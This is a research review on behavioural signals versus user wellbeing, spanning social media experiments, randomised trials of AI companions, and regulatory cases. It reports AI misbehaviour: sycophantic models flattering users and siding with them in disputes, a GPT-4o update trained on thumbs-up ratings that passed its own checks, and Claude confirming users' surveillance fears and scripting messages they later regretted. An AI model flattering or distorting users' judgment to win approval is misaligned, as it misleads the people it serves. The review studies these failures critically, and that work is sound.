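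This comparison covers a single moment, and the feed may already have influenced which accounts people followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. At the end, 11.7% of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch.

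Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts they found through the algorithm, so their chronological feed keeps showing them similar posts. Finding no change after turning off an algorithmic feed is therefore weak evidence that the feed never influenced anyone.

This is direct evidence of influence on real people, and an ordinary user model would miss it. Following an account looks like a deliberate choice, so the model would treat it as a sign of what the person wants, even if the feed had led them to it. But the effect was modest, and party loyalty, hostility between the parties and well-being did not change significantly. Rankings designed to reduce hostility may do better. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a 2026 experiment with 9,386 users, reports less polarisation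 without a loss of engagement.

### Giving up an app, or trying to

If people use social media more than they would like, cutting down might make them happier. The largest experiment found a small improvement. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and compared them with people who left for one week. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users.

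Leaving Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. People who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, and those who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it. The experiment therefore mostly compares using one app with using others, and provides little evidence about the effects of reducing screen time.

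Asking young adults to cut down on social media as a whole has produced null results. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 participants, who did not feel better when asked to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. But most of them did not stay within the limit. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* reports that participants in the first three experiments began at nearly three hours a day, and that only 10% of those with a time limit stayed under 30 minutes for even one week. In the fourth, more than half did not meet the 60-minute target on any of the 21 days.

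These experiments show that asking people to make drastic cuts doesn't work well, but they don't show what would happen if people did cut their use that much. Phone Dashboard users, by contrast, chose their own limits, and the software enforced them. Other trials have had better results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, cites an earlier review in which five of seven trials found a significant reduction in depressive symptoms.

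People's own accounts are more positive than most of these measurements. In a study for the UK government, 309 households with teenagers aged 13 to 17 tried one of three restrictions for a month: no social media apps, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or 15 minutes per app per day. All three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, according to CNA's *UK teens report sleep, wellbeing gains under social media restrictions, study shows*. Every household had a restriction, so there was no comparison group for estimating how much would have changed anyway. Families who expect a benefit may also be more likely to notice one.

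The study also shows that resistance to a limit is hard to interpret. Many teenagers got around the restrictions with tablets, laptops and old phones. LBC's *Teens without social media are less stressed and better rested* reports that some parents compared the irritability of the early days to withdrawal. But many teenagers, especially those who relied on Snapchat, also said they felt cut off from friends. A teenager who gets around the limit with an old phone may crave the app or may just want to know what friends are doing.

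### Habit or addiction?

Both surveys and experiments show that overuse is common. More than half of the participants in *Digital Addiction* said they used their phones too much, and most of those offered limits used them. Researchers disagree about whether to call this addiction.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that for most people, social media use is a habit rather than an addiction. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) describes their survey of 380 American adults who used Instagram. While 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media contribute to this gap. In three years of US news coverage, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

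The 2% figure amounts to about eight people, so it is imprecise. The survey included anyone who used Instagram at least monthly, according to Nautilus. The average age was 44, which Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), calls the study's most important limitation. She recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30.

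Esther Rincón, a psychology researcher quoted on the same page, agrees that habit and addiction are different, but argues that social media addiction exists. She says it closely resembles addiction to a substance, because people need more and more time online to get the same effect, feel irritable or low when they can't get it, and continue even when their sleep, work or family life suffers. Rincón reports very serious cases, including among children, but says that patients usually seek help for another problem, such as depression or a substance addiction, and rarely for Instagram itself. A survey of a few hundred ordinary users could easily miss such cases.

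Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, takes a position between the two. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), she accepts that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious harm to their lives, but not for the vast majority of users.

Laboratory evidence does not settle the dispute. In *The psychophysiology of Instagram*, Wadsley and Ihssen measured people's physical responses and found that people were in a state of unpleasant arousal when they stopped using the app. This might be a mild form of withdrawal, but it might also be an ordinary dislike of being interrupted, which people may also feel when reading a novel.

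Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. In *Digital Addiction*, 41% of participants often or always experienced at least one of nine signs of more severe addiction, compared with Anderson and Wood's 2%. The 41% is higher partly because a person needed only one sign to count, and the signs include procrastinating on the phone and losing sleep because of it. On average, each sign applied to 11% of people. The questions also concerned phones in general, during the first months of the pandemic.

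The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use is compatible with a low rate of clinical addiction. Someone who watches for half an hour longer than planned each evening adds to the 31%, even if they have never tried to stop and have come to no harm. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song conclude in their 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, that "many people are addicted to social media". The estimate supports that conclusion under the economic definition of addiction, but not under the clinical one.

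### What a user model would need to know

To recognise a habit, a user model would need data on cues and context: the time and place, what the person was doing just before, whether a notification arrived, and how often they had opened the app in the same situation. If the cue disappears, a habitual user should open the app less and hardly miss it. Turning off notifications or keeping the phone out of sight may be enough to help such a person.

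Someone who craves the app will look for it without a notification. To recognise addiction, a user model would need evidence of craving, harm, and failed attempts to stop. That evidence would have to come from asking users, because someone who deletes the app and later reinstalls it may have been trying to stop, or may only have needed the storage space for a holiday.

Asking people about addiction also carries a risk. In a second experiment, Anderson and Wood had some of 824 Instagram users think of their use as an addiction before answering questions about it. These users felt less in control of their use than the other participants, and blamed both themselves and the platform more. An app that tells habitual users they are addicted could therefore make it harder for them to change.

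A company could test whether a feature is addictive without labelling any user as addicted. In the brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song propose that a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that is merely engaging makes people want more of it in future. An app could test autoplay by asking users today whether they want it on tomorrow, then comparing their answers with how long they watch when it is on.

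## Randomised trials of AI assistants and companions

Experiments on social media mostly change how long people use an app. With an AI assistant, researchers can also change how it behaves, randomly assign people to different versions, and compare the groups weeks later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using an assistant whose warmth they could adjust in small steps. They wanted to know whether wanting and liking, which Robinson and Berridge distinguish in drug use, also diverge when an AI behaves like a friend.

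### Setting the dose

Kirk and colleagues call an AI relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses a personality, claims to have emotions or experiences, reveals more about itself over time and signals that it is invested in the user. A written instruction to behave this way controls the behaviour only roughly, and a user can override it by asking for a different style.

They used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

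$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The model's own numbers are $h$, the steering vector is $v$, and $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 the researchers add one copy of $v$, and at −1 they subtract one. To find $v$, they had language models write thousands of conversations, each with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one impersonal. They then adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal ones more likely.

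Strong doses of steering were hard to override. When simulated users asked the AI to change its style halfway through a conversation, the style of strongly steered versions shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for versions that relied on instructions. In a separate test, 297 people perceived the AI as more relationship-seeking with each increase in the dose, with little loss of coherence.

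But along with warmth, the vector changed sycophancy, which rose on a standard test from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but the warmer versions were probably also more flattering, so the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to Llama 3.1 70B for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to one of five doses, to conversations about either emotional matters or government policy, and to an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

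### Liking faded while attachment grew

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (doses above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (doses below 0) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
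| The AI understood them | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster at higher doses |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster at higher doses |
| They were likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. The relationship-seeking versions' lead therefore shrank by 0.36 points per session, or 6.8 points between the first session and the twentieth. Part of this change came from people getting used to the relationship-seeking versions, but slightly more than half came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones more.

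Kirk and colleagues measure wanting by people's sadness at parting from the AI. This sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI for good and not just for a weekend, as in earlier weeks. Some of the apparent growth in wanting may therefore be an ordinary dislike of endings. The question about future companionship gives better evidence that wanting grew, because the relationship-seeking versions increased people's interest after four weeks of conversations but had no significant effect a month after a single conversation.

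The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high in the four-week trial as in the single-session trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Within the four-week trial, the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version.

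Engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.5, and people liked the AI less at the full dose. A developer who tuned the dose for the best ratings would therefore end up close to the dose that creates the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking had been increasing, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28.

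Memory, by contrast, had little effect on liking or attachment, although people noticed when the AI had it.

### One extra case in 23

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
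| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% of people whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. That figure covers every dose, including the coldest, and is lower than chance would produce. Liking fell for 41.1% of people and sadness rose for 68.2%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two trends were unrelated. In most people, wanting, as measured by sadness, moved in the same direction as liking.

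The comparison between doses is better evidence that a relationship-seeking AI can cause this pattern. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%, so most of the people who showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking AI would probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding one too. The estimate rises to one additional case in 11, or about 27% against 18%, when emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking AI are compared with political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

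The first of these estimates is statistically fragile. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it at about 0.05. The sorting also depends only on the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking dipped slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts as a case. People could count as cases without reporting harm or a failed attempt to stop, so the figures are weak evidence about addiction.

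### No clear gain in well-being

Attachment to an AI might be worth having if the AI also made people happier or less lonely. After a single conversation, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking AI were in a slightly better mood (by 2.5 points out of 100), but the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the dose made no difference to emotional health, and the confidence interval excluded effects larger than about 0.05 standard deviations. Social health did not differ significantly either.

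After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something more beneficial rather than do direct harm. This explanation relies on comparing the two trials, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation.

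Three other studies tested products that people already use. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had people chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika, a companion app, with word games such as Wordle (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). At Microsoft, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked people to talk to one of four assistants for ten minutes a day about their own feelings and relationships (*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 2025).

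| Study | People and length | Comparison | Loneliness or social life | Attachment or later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | No significant difference | More sadness at parting, more interest in AI companionship |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text or voice, and three kinds of topic | No significant difference in the updated report | No significant difference in the updated report |
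| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Word games | No significant difference | Fewer people kept using the chatbot than kept playing the games |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 who finished, five weeks | Ordinary use of AI and the internet | No significant difference in how much people liked being with others | More attachment, no more dependence |

In these studies, spending a few minutes a day with an AI assistant or companion did not noticeably change people's social lives over three to five weeks. The smaller studies are weak evidence that the products are safe or useless, because they could detect only large effects. The Replika trial, with about 78 people in each group, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is many times the benefit that Allcott and colleagues measured when people left Facebook.

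In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who used text. But the type of chatbot affected daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the more expressive voice. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can create a difference where there is none. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that Fang and colleagues' updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

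People who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers did not assign how long people talked, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as a bad month, may have made them both lonelier and more likely to use it. The average participant used it for 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot for hours.

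*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a newer experiment on 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI for either one day or two weeks, and paid them to do so. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence about the effect of habitual use than the correlation that Fang and colleagues found. The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical guidance and information, so the effect may have little to do with companionship. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude the people most attached to it.

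Some chatbots may do people good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a six-week study in which a companion designed for wellness improved students' well-being compared with students who did not get the app. It also cites an experiment in which texting daily with a chatbot relieved loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen student or other peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

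### Attachment, dependence and coming back

In the Microsoft study, attachment to AI rose by 61% in the group that used it for emotional support and by 28% in the comparison group. These percentages make the change look larger than it was, because attachment was rated on a five-point scale, where moving from 1 to 2 doubles a person's score. The average participant still disagreed with the statement that they felt attached, but 36 of the 89 people in the emotional-support group agreed with it by the end.

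Chandra and colleagues measured dependence with questions on topics such as withdrawal and loss of control, and it rose no more in that group than in the other. People can grow fond of an assistant without losing control of how much they use it, at least over five weeks. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, and those who stayed received repeated reminders that researchers could read their conversations. People engage differently when they know someone is logging the conversation, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026).

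Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, 14 of 65 people (22%) in the chatbot group said they had used the chatbot since the trial ended, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group who said they had kept playing. The researchers conclude that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games. Continued use is a rough measure of habit, since people may have kept playing because they enjoyed the games and had a new puzzle every day. But the result is a useful check on Kirk and colleagues' question about future companionship, which measured only what people expected to do.

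People's choice of whom to turn to for support may change more readily than their loneliness. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) returned to the trial of 981 ChatGPT users and compared whom the users wanted to talk to about personal issues before and after the 28 days.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
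| Anything they liked | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Almost no change | Almost no change |

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) explains that participants answered separately about AI and about humans, so a person could choose both. The drop in preference for humans therefore did not follow automatically from the rise in preference for AI. Because the study assigned topics at random, the differences between the groups are evidence of influence.

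Shi and colleagues argue that people come to this kind of support without planning to, for example when a request for help with a tense email turns into a conversation about the colleague. A good experience then makes another such conversation more likely, which they call path dependence. The trial supports the first step, a change in stated preference, but it did not follow people for long enough to show whether they then confided less in their friends.

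### Advice that people prefer

Experiments on sycophancy show the clearest conflict between what people like and what may be good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approve of what a user has done. On requests for advice, the models approved about 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

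They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI was randomly assigned to take the participant's side or disapprove. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered only two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people.

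In the live conversations, people whose AI took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% better, trusted the AI more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the imagined disputes, 50% of participants who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

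In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The comparison AI was also instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so the experiments show the difference between an approving AI and a disapproving one. Results for an AI that did neither might have fallen anywhere in between.

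Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing comparison with a neutral assistant. This assistant offered several perspectives, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. The two teams measured different things, but the result suggests that disapproval accounts for some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

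Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial, which earlier work on sycophancy lacked. They assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI, and included 1,364 of them in the analysis. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, many of which involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic AI moved 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to treating it as a source of advice equal to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing those interactions with the AI, because they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their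 lives. Emotional well-being did not differ between the groups.

The choice of dilemmas probably made the effects larger than they would be in everyday use. But the AI, unlike a growing number of commercial assistants, retained nothing from earlier conversations, which may have made the effects smaller.

Participants in this trial came to feel slightly more understood by the AI over three weeks, while those in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to feel less understood. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which also used repeated sessions, people felt closer to the AI and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on, whichever version they had. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants spent the month debating policy with an AI that argued for one side, which may partly explain the difference.

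### What a rating after one conversation misses

Developers usually train assistants on judgments of single answers or conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking AI scored 11 points higher for engagingness after the first session, but only 7.4 points higher on average over the month. A developer who relied on the first-session ratings would have overestimated its average lead by about half.

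Asking the same question later would shrink this error but not change the decision, since the relationship-seeking AI was still 4 points ahead at the twentieth session. Asking people after a month whether they wanted more AI companionship would also favour the relationship-seeking version, and a developer who counted that as success would be rewarding attachment. A survey of well-being would not have counted against it, because well-being did not differ between the versions. Given Kirk and colleagues' results, developers still have to make a judgment about an AI that people miss more and that does them no measurable good.

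Asking people about a sycophantic AI later can change which version a company would choose to release. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people who were not in the longer trial talk briefly to all three versions of their AI, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. A company that ran only this test would release the version that left people in the longer trial less satisfied with their social lives.

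The short test would need about 40 people and one sitting to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference as strong as 54.6% among three options. Detecting the drop in social satisfaction with the same reliability would take about 400 people for each version and three weeks.

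## Evidence from deployed products, regulators and courts

Randomised trials of AI assistants have followed a few thousand volunteers for a few weeks. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The companies that run such products hold records of what their users do, but outsiders mostly learn about them when a company publishes an analysis or a regulator or court obtains documents.

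### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

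A small change in the weights can be enough. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average of the two signals, the honest answer wins as long as the ratings make up less than about 29% of it. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.61. (These figures are invented. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

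Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had begun to reward, so it was a poor way to discover that the ratings were misleading.

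OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead. It recognised the problem only after the full release, while monitoring usage and user feedback for two days.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ibrahim and colleagues' later three-week trial of a sycophantic assistant supports this explanation. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, test for sycophancy, and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

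The episode is strong evidence that a harmful change can pass a company's usual measurements, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the change. The same update also altered how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports a test of the update without the thumbs-up signal, which would have shown how much it contributed.

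### Regret in conversations with Claude

People often tell an assistant about their intentions and regrets, neither of which a viewing log records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such statements in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

By one definition, a person is disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, someone going through a difficult time might ask Claude whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, it may distort the person's beliefs. If it tells them to put self-protection before communication, it may replace their values with its own. If it writes an angry message and they send it unchanged, they may do something they would not otherwise have done.

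A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also had Claude look for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user writing back to say they regretted sending a message.

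To study users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table's frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate when the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
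| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but they add up because assistants have so many users. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of roughly 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 severe cases a day. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

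The exact frequencies are uncertain. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human's, but it could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". Moderate potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If Claude had wrongly rated a tenth of these moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up roughly half of the severe cases. It could equally have rated severe cases too low. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the figures as precise.

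The ratings are the most important result for user models because a company that trained on them would reward the conversations most likely to distort people's judgment. In some of these conversations, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others it wrote complete scripts for messages to partners and relatives, and some users who sent such messages came back and wrote "it wasn't me".

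Asking people later would catch some of these cases. Users who appeared to have acted against their values gave below-average ratings, though this is partly a result of the method, because Sharma and colleagues identified such cases partly by expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and still rated the conversations highly. They resemble Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, who is content once he has become a conspiracy theorist. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would not help them unless they eventually discovered their mistake.

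The high ratings have other possible explanations. People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. They had also usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" Some may sincerely want to hand over a decision, as people do with doctors. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer.

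They also tested whether a reward model would discourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite such answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, not merely popular ones. Its picks were about as disempowering as answers chosen at random. The model therefore didn't favour disempowering answers, which users seemed to prefer, but it did little to discourage them.

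The study also found signs of dependence that a viewing log would not show. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe reliance on Claude. In a group of these, users worried about losing access and kept returning compulsively after saying they intended to manage on their own, which comes close to a failed attempt to stop. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone stayed away for a week and then came back. Anthropic says its safeguards also mainly check individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

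Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The models changed during that period, but the people who gave ratings and their willingness to discuss personal problems may have changed too. The researchers could not determine how much each factor contributed to the increase.

Only Anthropic could have done this study, because only it had the conversations. Outside researchers usually have to rely on company analyses like this one or on public collections of conversations that over-represent casual use. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data.

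### The European Commission's case against TikTok

Regulators can demand data that a company has not chosen to publish. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission enforces it. The Commission has made two preliminary findings against TikTok about how the company interprets its users' behaviour.

The first, in February 2026, covered addictive design, including autoplay, notifications and an endless feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural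 addiction.

Any company with an app can find both signs in its ordinary logs. Neither proves addiction, but the company could use them, at very little cost, to decide which users to ask about failed attempts to cut down.

The Commission also found that TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, including at night, and to switch off endless scrolling "over time". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Computer Weekly reported.

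The second finding, on 6 November 2026, was about the ranking itself. The Commission said the For You feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, if someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and shows them more. They can press "not interested", but the algorithm gives more weight to how long they watch than to what they say they want.

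X's published weights show how viewing time can outweigh a press of the "not interested" button. In August 2026 the weight was −43.2 for a press and 0.004 for each second of viewing. If the system were certain that a user would press the button, the penalty would cancel three hours of predicted viewing. But people seldom press it, and when the predicted chance is 0.1%, the penalty is only 0.0432, which about 11 seconds of predicted viewing would cancel. TikTok's weights may be quite different.

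Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because their concern was repetition. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, that "not interested" stopped working after a while, and that TikTok's own methods of varying the feed were ineffective.

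The investigators' claim about the algorithm is easier to check than their claim about harm. They can observe whether a feed keeps showing similar videos after a user objects. To show that the videos make people sadder, they have to rule out that sad people seek out sad videos. The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the results. But the Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess and reduce risks, so it does not have to prove that TikTok made any particular person ill.

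The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal. This would help someone who keeps pressing "not interested" and then watches anyway, but it would do less for someone who now asks for more diet videos after their feed has drawn them into extreme dieting.

TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Neither of the Commission's findings is a final decision. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond, and if the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

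The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation inspired this rule. The rule's effect would depend on how strictly courts interpreted "solely", since a company might argue that adding a single survey question was enough to comply.

### The Los Angeles verdict

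In the United States, thousands of young people, school districts and local governments are suing social media companies. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, reports about 9,800 pending cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of the young people's cases to reach trial.

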